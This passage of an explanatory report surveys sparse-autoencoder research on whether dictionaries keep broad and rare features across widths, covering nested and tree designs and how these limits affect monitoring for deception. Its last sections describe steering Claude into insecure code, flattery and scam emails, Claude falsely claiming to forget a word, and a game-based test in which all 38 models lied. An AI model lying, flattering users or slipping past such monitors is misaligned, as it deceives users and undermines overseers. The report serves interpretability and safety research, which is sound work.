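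Proving that the same features survive in a larger dictionary requires an assumption about what activations are made of. Peng and colleagues assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features. They prove that if the features occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K latents at once. They compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and saves a word by coining "sidewalktree", but then also needs "nosidewalk" to describe a tree in a field. Their recovery theorem extends the argument to dictionaries too small to be exact, and predicts that sufficiently common features appear in every larger dictionary.

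### What does doubling the width add?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries by moving latents between them, a method called stitching. The researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, so the researchers counted them as novel.

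The version of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* submitted for peer review compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and counts 657 latents in the larger one, or 43 percent, as novel. Exactly half would be novel if the larger dictionary kept every latent from the smaller one unchanged and added only novel ones. The other 879 latents represent roughly what the smaller dictionary's 768 did, so about a hundred of the additional latents describe the same material in finer detail. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, about half of the 18 percent difference between the two dictionaries.

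One novel latent in the larger dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error is 3.29 where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. In the larger dictionary, the gap is about half as large, at 2.52 and 2.23. The smaller dictionary apparently left the phrase mostly unreconstructed.

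Many of the remaining latents are sparser versions of old ones, and swapping them in for their counterparts usually lowered L0. Some resemble several old latents at once, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. Leask and colleagues studied these combinations with the second SAE that split the Einstein latent into parts. They trained it on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their dictionaries. Using about four of its 2,304 entries per latent, it explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. Its entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents, so a large dictionary can contain what a small one had, but in combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features.

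### How much do two runs at the same width differ?

Some of the difference between two dictionaries comes from the random numbers SAEs start training from, rather than from width. Estimates of this effect vary greatly. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries of 3,072 latents, 94 percent of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to at least one latent in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite overlaps as low as 30 percent in earlier work on standard SAEs.

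Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure how well the features from separate training runs agree, and that good training can make this agreement high. They trained several kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, each from three random starts. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. TopK SAEs reached an average of about 0.80, but agreement depended heavily on how often a latent fired.

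| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity also varies within each group, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3 in the two rarest groups. Paired latents with low similarity usually represent different subjects. When a language model compared automatically written descriptions of paired latents, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 on average, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1. The lying feature in the four-feature example occurs ten times per million tokens, so it would belong in the second row of the table if it had a latent. The table leaves out features that neither run found.

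Training runs can disagree because an SAE has more latents than it needs or because it has too few. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features. Its latents matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because the surplus latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60. A real dictionary can have both problems at once. When some groups of features were more common than others, the number of latents per group grew as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. A group ten times as common therefore got about 25 times as many latents, while rare groups got too few to represent all their features.

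### Persistence from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of persistence so far. They used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn each text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of 90 million texts from 13 datasets, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. They let 32 latents be active in the narrowest dictionaries and 128 in the widest.

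They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. For comparison, they also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries from a different random start.

| Width | Gemini: matched in a second run at the same width | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
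| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At 4,096 latents, persistence is not far below the agreement between two runs at the same width, so widening the dictionary seems to cause little of the turnover. At 32,768, both figures are much lower, even though a latent needs matches in only two larger dictionaries, instead of five, to count as persistent. The number of persistent latents still grows, from 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as one would expect if larger dictionaries contained longer prefixes.

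A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard, because a latent that mixes two orthogonal features equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them. Such a latent for deception and fiction together would count as matching a later latent for deception alone. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fire, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 across the texts. By that measure, 59.7 percent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 were persistent. In simulations where the SAE could use far fewer latents than there were active features, many directions persisted although their firing patterns did not.

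Changing the training data had a larger effect. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five text mixtures, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Each pair of dictionaries shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave overlaps of at most 15 percent and typically about 1 percent. Two runs on identical data would also disagree on many latents at this size, so the change of data probably explains only part of the mismatch.

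Prevalence strongly predicted whether a latent appeared in both dictionaries in each comparison. For dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 percent of cases. Latents that were common in both training sets were also more likely to appear in both dictionaries.

### Broad features that vanish and return

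Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers families of one parent feature and two children. The parent is active whenever a child is, and exactly one child is active at a time. With pᵢ as the prevalence of the parent in family i, and T now adding up the prevalence of families instead of single features, a dictionary of m latents recovers the parent and both children if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m/3)

The division by three reflects the three latents that each family needs. Here recovery means only that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as each feature. The directions are not unique, because for a parent direction p and a child direction c, with strengths f and g,

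f·p + g·c = (f + λg)·p + g·(c − λp)

for any λ. When λ is positive, the two latents on the right fire on exactly the same inputs as the original features. When λ is negative, the equation describes absorption. A latent can't be negative, so that rearrangement is exact only if the child is never too strong compared with the parent. The theorem assumes that strengths vary freely, which rules it out. It also gives the dictionary no reward for using fewer latents than the allowed number, whereas an L1 or JumpReLU penalty does.

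The theorem predicts that a parent latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. Peng and colleagues checked this with words sorted by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological group. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified its members in half of the data and tested it on the other half. Averaged over categories, both broad and narrow groups were easiest to identify at dictionary widths of 65,536 or 131,072.

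One of the clearest returns was for words that begin with "a". The table shows the share of words on which the best "a" latent for Gemini fired.

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the words that the "a" latent missed. At width 131,072, the dictionary had both these narrow latents and a broad one that covered nearly all the words.

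However, the widest dictionary could use 128 latents per text, while the other two could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared, though they did not include a dictionary of 2,048 latents in this test. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from setting L0, the number of latents active per text, too low. The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence that width alone restores broad features. It fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that absorption worsens as width increases and lessens as L0 increases.

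Using a high L0 at every width does not fully solve the problem either. With 128 active latents, persistence at width 4,096 fell from 72.6 to 58.7 percent for Gemini and from 69.4 to 63.6 percent for Nemotron. The best L0 may rise with width, which would make it harder to compare dictionaries of different widths at the same L0.

### Mixed latents that later separate

Peng and colleagues explain both the loss and the return by treating true features as atoms and the latents of small dictionaries as molecules, which combine several features. Suppose a model represents cats as "pet" plus "cat" and dogs as "pet" plus "dog", with every feature at strength 1.

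- A dictionary with one latent for the family learns a mixture with two parts "pet", one part "cat" and one part "dog". It fires on all pets and leaves a squared error of 0.5.
- With two latents, the dictionary learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". The error is zero, but no latent fires on all pets.
- Three latents can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and the broad latent is back.

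The last step doesn't follow from reconstruction error in this example, because two mixed latents already reconstruct it perfectly, with one active latent per animal instead of two. Separate latents become useful if the strengths vary, because a fixed mixture cannot reproduce the activation for a text that is strongly about pets and only slightly about cats. So the return of a broad deception latent would depend on whether the model represents general deception with a strength that varies independently of the particular kind.

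One Gemini latent at width 4,096 is a mixture that fires on the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations, and the Transformers toy and film franchise. The researchers rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the largest dictionary, with about 5 percent of its squared length left over. Jeong and Kim's formula suggests that 17 entries out of 131,072 would leave about 88 percent of a random direction of that size, so the match is very unlikely to be an accident. The larger dictionary's latents may themselves be divisible, and Peng and colleagues call them proxies for the true features.

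Leask and colleagues describe large dictionaries whose latents are combinations of latents from small ones, while Peng and colleagues describe the reverse. Both can be right, because either too few latents or too low an L0 can mix features. The L0 of Leask and colleagues' SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while their width grew 128-fold, so Peng and colleagues' account predicts the combinations that Leask and colleagues found. It also predicts that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had too low an L0. The latents around the Golden Gate Bridge in those dictionaries, such as those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, point in similar directions and may all contain a shared San Francisco feature. Neither study has tested this explanation by varying width and L0 together on a model that generates text.

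### From common features to rare ones

The figure of about 70 percent describes fairly common features. With 32 of 4,096 latents active on each text, the average latent fires on about one text in 128. Even in the largest dictionary, the average latent fires on about one text in 1,000. The experiments show that persistence falls as features become rarer, but they provide little other evidence about a feature present in one text in a million.

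The choice of models also matters. An embedding model doesn't generate replies, so it can't deceive a user. It may represent texts about lying, and a latent for lying could well persist across dictionary widths without revealing anything about how a chat model represents its own lies. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M do generate text, but they are small and were not trained as assistants.

Researchers could still test a particular deception latent by retraining the dictionary and looking for the latent again. If it doesn't reappear, it may still have been genuine. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, so a feature present on one token in a million would appear only 500 times, and a second run might miss it. If the latent does reappear, it may still be a mixture of features, because the same shortage of latents and the same co-occurring features can produce the same mixture in every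 run. Repeating the search at several widths and L0 values would be more informative than changing only the random seed, because a mixture should separate into its component features as the limits on width and L0 loosen.

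## Can one dictionary keep both broad and narrow features?

A small dictionary has too few latents to separate some features, so it merges them, while the broad latents of a large dictionary tend to miss some cases they should cover. Training several dictionaries of different widths doesn't solve this, because latents from one width often have no counterpart in the next. Some researchers therefore train a single wide dictionary whose first latents must also work as a small dictionary. Wavelets, which are well understood in signal processing, similarly describe a signal coarsely and then add detail.

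### Approximation and detail

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat published the theory of multiresolution analysis in 1989. Consider signals made of eight numbers. Let V₀ contain the signals that are constant throughout, V₁ those that are constant on each half, V₂ those that are constant on each quarter, and V₃ all signals. A signal that is constant throughout is also constant on each half, and so on, so these approximation spaces are nested:

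V₀ ⊂ V₁ ⊂ V₂ ⊂ V₃

Each space consists of the previous one plus a detail space:

Vⱼ₊₁ = Vⱼ ⊕ Wⱼ

Wⱼ contains the signals in Vⱼ₊₁ that are at right angles to everything in Vⱼ. The symbol ⊕ means that every signal in Vⱼ₊₁ splits in exactly one way into a part from Vⱼ and a part from Wⱼ. All details at one level have the same shape, here a step up followed by a step down, at different positions, and the next level uses that shape at half the width. These shapes are called wavelets. In Mallat's general theory, signals are functions on a line, the halving never stops, and smoother shapes can replace the step.

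Take the signal 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, which is flat except for one spike.

| Space | Best approximation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 56 |
| V₁ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 48 |
| V₂ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 32 |
| V₃ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 0 |

One wavelet from each level is enough to rebuild the signal from its average. The coarsest removes 8 units of error, the next removes 16, and the finest removes 32. Because the wavelets are orthogonal, the amount each one removes doesn't depend on which others the receiver already has.

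Sending the coarsest wavelet first therefore works poorly for this signal. The error falls from 56 to 48, 32 and 0, whereas starting with the finest wavelet reduces it to 24, 8 and 0. Jerome Shapiro's 1993 image coder uses this largest-first order to produce an embedded code, a single stream of bits that the receiver can cut off at any point and still decode.

The coder starts with a high threshold and halves it on every pass. In the example, the average and the three wavelets have coefficients of about 8.5, 2.8, 4.0 and 5.7, ignoring signs. With a threshold of 8, the coder encodes only the average. At 4 it adds the two finer wavelets, and at 2 the coarsest. Each pass also adds a bit of precision to the coefficients already encoded. To save bits on positions, the coder uses one symbol when a coefficient and all the finer ones at the same place are below the threshold. This shortcut works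 less well for an isolated spike. At a threshold of 4, the coarsest wavelet's coefficient is too small but the finer ones beneath it are not, so the coder has to mark an exception.

A dictionary can be nested as wavelets are, since its first 6,000 latents can reconstruct anything its first 2,000 can. The rest of wavelet theory carries over less well. Wavelets are fixed in advance, so one exists for a spike in the last position even if no signal has had a spike there, but a learned dictionary has a latent for a rare feature only if training produced one. Latents also overlap, so the best value for a broad latent can depend on which narrow latents are available. Wavelets halve in width at every level, but no rule determines how much narrower invoice fraud is than deception.

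### A separate error for each cut-off

The best-known design of this kind is the nested, or Matryoshka, SAE of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main dictionaries have 65,536 latents and five cut-offs. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the loss is

‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

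plus the usual term that revives dead latents. The first 2,048 latents enter all five errors, while the last 34,816 enter only one. The encoder runs once, so a latent has the same value in every reconstruction.

This loss discourages absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one. In the earlier example, the parent feature is active on 10 percent of tokens and the child on 2 percent. If a cut-off separates their latents, the inner reconstruction can use only the parent's. When that latent fires wherever the parent is present, the inner reconstruction misses only the child, for an average error of 0.02. Under full absorption, the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present, so the inner reconstruction misses both features on those tokens and the average error is 0.04. Absorption still saves 0.02 active latents per token, but this now outweighs the added error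 only if the penalty for each active latent is above 1.

A little absorption can remain under an L1 penalty of strength λ. If the parent latent weakens from 1 to 1 − δ when the child is present, the inner error on those tokens rises by δ² and the penalty falls by λδ. The total loss is smallest at δ = λ/2.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on an artificial tree of features, in which each child could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent failed to fire when one of the children was present. A nested SAE of the same size recovered the parents and children almost perfectly, though their directions overlapped slightly.

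The same effect appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and also a broad one that still fired on both.

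The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens. The baseline below is an SAE that differs only in lacking the nested loss. Both SAEs have an L0 of 40.

| | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested SAE also made it easier to remove one concept without disturbing others. Its latents had less in common with each other: a second SAE trained on the latent directions of a nested dictionary with 36,864 latents explained 42 percent of their variance, compared with 55 percent for an ordinary dictionary. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most scores held steady or improved for the nested design but often got worse for other designs.

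The nested SAE reconstructs activations only slightly worse than a non-nested one. At higher L0s (more features active per token), replacing Gemma's activations with reconstructions from either SAE harmed the model's predictions about equally. The nested SAE took about 50 percent longer to train. On models that play chess and Othello, where the true features are known, it had no clear advantage.

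### Merging in the first level

Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that nested training reduces absorption but increases merging, because the first level of a nested SAE is itself a narrow dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues' first level has 2,048 latents, well within the range where merging was worst.

The parent and child can illustrate this too. By the tilt formula, the parent's latent would take on 0.2 of the child's direction in a dictionary with a single latent. In a nested SAE, the outer error counteracts this tilt. If τ is the amount of the child in the parent's latent, the inner and outer errors add up to

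0.16τ² + 0.02(1 − τ)²

which is smallest at τ = 0.11. So the second term in the loss nearly halves the merging but doesn't remove it.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving the levels different weights in the loss. Suppose the inner error has weight w and the L1 penalty is 0.1. Treating the two effects separately, the example gives

| Weight of the inner error | Drop in the parent latent when the child is present | Amount of the child in the parent latent |
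|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.17 |

Lowering the weight reduces merging but increases absorption, so the best setting depends on which does more harm. Chanin and colleagues report that tuning the weights makes latents cleaner overall, although both problems remain. Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of latents each level adds. Gemma's predictions from the reconstructions improved, but absorption got worse, so they kept equal weights. This doesn't contradict Chanin and colleagues' finding, since other weights might do better.

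### Cutting an ordinary dictionary

A simpler way to get a small dictionary from a large one is to sort the latents by importance and keep the first few thousand. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this with nested training on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B. Sorting latents by their average squared value gave lower reconstruction error than sorting them by how often they fire. In the four-feature example, the average squared value is p·a², which is lowest for the latent for lying, so this method would remove that latent first.

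The researchers also measured how quickly importance falls along the sorted list in ordinary dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. Over the middle of the list, a latent's frequency is roughly proportional to its rank to the power −α, with α between 1.00 and 1.20. Its average squared value follows the same pattern, with α between 1.03 and 1.27. Near the end of the list, both fall faster than these power laws.

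If features had the same exponents as these latents, Peng and colleagues' recovery guarantee would cover almost none of them. But latents can fire more or less often than the features they represent, because of merging, splitting and absorption. Training on only 50 million tokens may also have left rare latents poorly developed. Peter and Søgaard measured frequencies on 100,000 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of not firing at all in such a sample, so their data provide little evidence about features as rare as lying in the four-feature example.

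Nested SAEs reconstructed better than sorted and cut ones at every size tested, and about as well as ordinary SAEs at full size. A large dictionary cut only in half did surprisingly well, performing about as well as one trained from scratch at the smaller size. But when the target was 16,000 latents, cutting down a dictionary of 32,000 worked better than cutting down one of 65,000. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, since a cut can discard some of the latents that share a concept.

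The ordinary latents were easier to interpret, and cutting doesn't change the latents that remain. Each latent's interpretability score was the correlation between its actual values and those a language model predicted from a written description. In the nested SAE, the average score was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost set. Bussmann and colleagues found nested and ordinary latents about equally interpretable, but they used a later layer, ten times as much training text and a different scoring method, any of which could explain the difference. If the decline towards the outer latents is general, it would affect rare features most, because they belong among the outer latents.

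Importance can also mean influence on the model's predictions. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly train a nested SAE, keep the most influential latents from its first level, and build the next SAE around them. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, they had a core of 197 latents to reuse in new dictionaries. They score each latent by multiplying its value on each token by how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to the latent's direction, then taking a high percentile over tokens, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, a latent that is inactive on more than 99 percent of tokens would score zero and never enter the core, however strongly it affects the model when it fires.

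### Dictionaries with explicit trees

A nested SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Several designs from 2026 add these links.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each latent a parent and let it fire only when the parent does:

child's value = its usual value if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

Latents with no other parent sit under an imaginary root that is always active. The loss adds up the errors at each depth of the tree, as in a nested SAE.

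The gate alone does not ensure that parent and child are related in meaning. In one tree, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was always active on those words, but only weakly. Cao and colleagues therefore also test whether the two latents are related. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, then check whether the directions of both latents are among the five closest to the probe's. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, many more pairs passed this test in Tree SAEs than in nested or ordinary SAEs. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as nested SAEs and reconstructed activations better.

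Gating creates a risk for monitoring because it prevents a narrow latent from firing on cases that the broad one misses, whereas under absorption the narrow latent still fires on them. Suppose a latent for lying is gated by one for conversation that fires on 90 percent of conversation tokens. The lying latent will miss 10 percent of lies, or more if the conversation latent's misses are concentrated on lies.

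Tree SAEs also assign most of their children to parents that fire often. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to the parents with the most accumulated loss per child, and a parent accumulates loss on every token where it fires. If three parents had accumulated 600, 300 and 100 units of loss, ten children would be split among them six, three and one.

In the sparsest two-level tree, about 26 of the 6,144 first-level latents are active per token, and there are 18,432 children to place. By a rough calculation that assumes the same loss on every token, a parent must fire on more than about one token in 700 to 900 to receive a child. The researchers also set a firm lower limit of one token in 50,000, because they judged that rarer latents should not be divided further. A general deception latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would not qualify, so the tree could not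 place fraud or manipulation beneath it. The rigid structure also leaves more dead latents than other designs do, and Cao and colleagues suggest softer gates as a remedy.

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains four separate dictionaries together, without a gate. They range in size from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Each latent in a larger dictionary gets the most similar latent in the next smaller one as its parent, except for the 20 percent with the weakest matches, which get none. An extra loss term penalizes the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions, and training occasionally swaps one for the other.

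On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 50, the largest of these dictionaries scored 0.922 for absorption, where higher is better, and an ordinary SAE of the same size scored 0.844. They explained almost the same share of the variance, at 71.0 and 71.2 percent. A child feature could still fire without its parent, which makes the links less reliable but avoids the gating problem.

The extra loss term could help a rare but broad feature, because it applies in full on every token where a child fires and the parent does not, however rare those tokens are. But the parent must already have a latent in a smaller dictionary. A deception feature that first gets a latent in the largest dictionary has no children, so the term would not help it.

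*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a gated design called HiSAE to divide concepts that people have already labeled. HiSAE keeps the k most active latents at the top level, then the most active entries in each one's own small dictionary. On artificial kitchen images, it found ingredients such as apples and then variants such as red apples. Models trained on the discovered concepts ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 80 percent of the time, for both ingredients and variants. These averages overstate the quality of the full set because they leave out discovered concepts that matched no known label well. The approach might work for deception if researchers had reliable labels for the broad concept, but Hill and colleagues tested it only on images.

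Another independent comparison on images, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results for trees. It tested six kinds of SAE, including the earlier two-level design that inspired HiSAE. In that design, parents and children fired together as intended, but the children were often broader than their parents or had no clear meaning. Nesting by width reduced absorption but produced mostly abstract latents. In both kinds of nested SAE tested, strong activity in a child still tended to reduce the parent's activity without bringing it to zero, which resembles the partial absorption in the parent-child calculation.

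### Does nesting help a rare feature?

The nested loss does not help rare features get a latent. If features are independent and orthogonal and each latent represents one of them, sorting the latents by p·a² minimizes the error at every cut-off. The best nested dictionary therefore contains the same features as the best ordinary one, in a fixed order. In the four-feature example, a nested dictionary of three latents still omits lying.

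Real dictionaries waste some latents on overlapping versions of common concepts. Nested training reduces that overlap, and the freed latents could represent rarer features. The available results neither confirm nor rule this out. Bussmann and colleagues tested common concepts such as first letters, professions, sentiment, languages, code and news topics. In one of their nested dictionaries, the first 6 percent of latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active on an average token. The last half accounted for only 3, so each latent in that half fired on average on about one token in 6,000.

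Nesting could protect a broad, rare feature from absorption if the feature already has a latent. Rarity doesn't weaken this protection, because the extra inner error and the saving from absorption occur on the same tokens. But a cut-off has to separate the broad latent from the narrow ones that would absorb its cases. By the one-over-N rule, the first 30,720 latents in Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary would hold features that occur more often than once in 30,720 tokens. If deception occurs once in 50,000 tokens and one form of it once in 60,000, both belong in the last group. No term in the loss separates them there, so absorption can proceed as in an ordinary SAE.

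A wider dictionary would fix this for some features. If the cut-offs kept the same proportions, the last one before the end would fall at 47 percent of the width. For a feature present on one token in 100,000 to come before that cut-off, the dictionary would need about 213,000 latents, roughly twice as many as it needs for an even chance of having a latent for the feature. The feature's rarer forms would then come after the cut-off, and the broad latent would keep firing on them.

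Cut-offs chosen at random during training can separate any two latents some of the time. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it separates the 50,000th from the 60,000th on about 15 percent of training steps, so the protection is weaker than with a cut-off that always lies between them. Peter and Søgaard found that random cut-offs improved their nested SAEs, while Bussmann and colleagues found them slightly worse on some tests.

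One of the nested designs in Grandien and colleagues' comparison varies L0 instead of width. The dictionary must reconstruct each activation from its few most active latents, then from progressively more. This is closer to Shapiro's largest-first order, and it suits rare but strong features. The lying feature is the strongest in the four-feature example, so on a token where the model lies, the lying latent would be among the first used and would count in every term of the loss. In the image experiments, this design produced the deepest hierarchies, with more than 1,100 latents at the third level or below, compared with at most about 80 for the others.

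Even so, the number of terms limits this advantage. With five values of L0, counting in every term can raise the lying latent's value relative to others by at most a factor of five. It would need a factor of more than 160 to displace the medicine latent from a dictionary of three latents.

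## What has been found about features for deception and other dangerous behaviour?

The one-over-N rule implies that a dictionary of ordinary width should have latents for deception as a topic but probably none for a model's own lies. Researchers have found many latents that seem to represent deception, insecure code, flattery and other dangers. In one experiment, most of the deception latents tested did not activate while models lied. However, Anthropic has reported latents that activated while one of its models covered up its own misconduct.

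### The latents Anthropic reported in 2024

Templeton and colleagues could not inspect millions of latents one by one, so they searched for those related to particular dangers. Usually they gave the model a prompt about a danger and looked at which latents fired most strongly. Many of these responded only to punctuation or single words, so they often used several prompts on one theme and kept the latents that fired on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. For insecure code, the researchers trained a classifier on the latents' activity over secure and vulnerable programs, and found a latent that separated the two.

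The searches found latents for backdoors in code, manipulation, scam emails, and biding one's time. The paper's longer list has ten latents under deception and social manipulation, nine of them from the largest dictionary. Four of the nine have similar descriptions: people or things that are deceived, people tricking others, people or institutions misleading the public, and people lying about what they have done. A general deception feature may have split into these four, but the descriptions alone cannot confirm this.

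To test whether a latent affects behavior, the researchers steered Claude with it. They divided each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, fixed the latent at a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back and ran the rest of the model. The values below are multiples of the latent's highest observed value.

| Latent | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
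| Insecure code | 5 | Wrote a program with a memory bug that it normally avoided |
| Flattery | 5 | Praised a user as a genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email instead of refusing |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word |

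All of these values are higher than the latents reached in ordinary text, so the experiments do not show what the latents do without steering. Templeton and colleagues suspect that steering needs such high values because related latents normally fire together, while steering changes only one.

The experiment in the last row of the table started from a false statement that Claude actually makes. When a user asks it to forget a word, Claude says it has, which is impossible for a model of its kind. The researchers looked at the latents active just before the answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Raising either this latent or one for openness and honesty made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. A search only for latents labeled "deception" would have missed both.

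Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn readers not to infer much from the existence of these latents. Claude's training text contained many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, so one would expect the model to represent them. Even a latent that fires while Claude talks about itself can have an innocent explanation. When the researchers asked questions such as "How do you feel?", the most active latents included one for self-aware AI that threatens humanity, but Claude might use that latent to explain that its makers trained it to be harmless. The researchers also warn that a dictionary could group the finer concepts of dishonesty into latents differently, which might change the results.

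### Seven of 22

The longer list includes 22 latents from the 1-million dictionary, and the rest come from the 34-million one. An outside reader compared the descriptions and judged that 15 of the 22 do not reappear in the larger dictionary, even in a related form. If that were the true rate, two thirds of the safety latents in one dictionary would disappear in a wider one, and researchers could not rely on a dictionary to contain any particular feature.

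Another reader replied that the list was probably not exhaustive, and the list itself supports this. All five of its latents under "situational awareness", including one for spying on someone, come from the smaller dictionary. Spying is common in ordinary text, so the larger dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, almost certainly has a latent for it. The researchers presumably searched only the smaller dictionary for this theme. If the list included only a third of the relevant latents in the larger dictionary, the comparison would find only about seven counterparts, even if all 22 latents had one.

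The seven matches are some evidence that a topic can keep a latent as the dictionary grows. The smaller dictionary's list has one latent for biological weapons, and the larger one's has several, including latents for terrorist use and for the threat in general. But similar descriptions don't guarantee that two latents activate on the same text. The 15 gaps are much weaker evidence that latents disappeared, though some may have. Fewer than half of the latents in Peng and colleagues' 32,768-latent dictionaries persisted in wider ones. Finding out would require comparing the latents' directions or the texts that activate them, and outsiders don't have Anthropic's dictionaries.

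### Silent latents in a game of lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions, into a test where lies are easy to identify. Each model received the transcript of a game in its sixth round, in which it was the hidden leader of the Fascists. It would win if the other players elected it president, and two of them had just demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The model was told that the rules banned lying in speeches, that nobody enforced the ban, and that it should play ruthlessly to win.

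All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and the rate of lying varied. Grok 3 lied least often, in 2 of 10 trials. Models also lied when the researchers replaced the political parties with snails and slugs.

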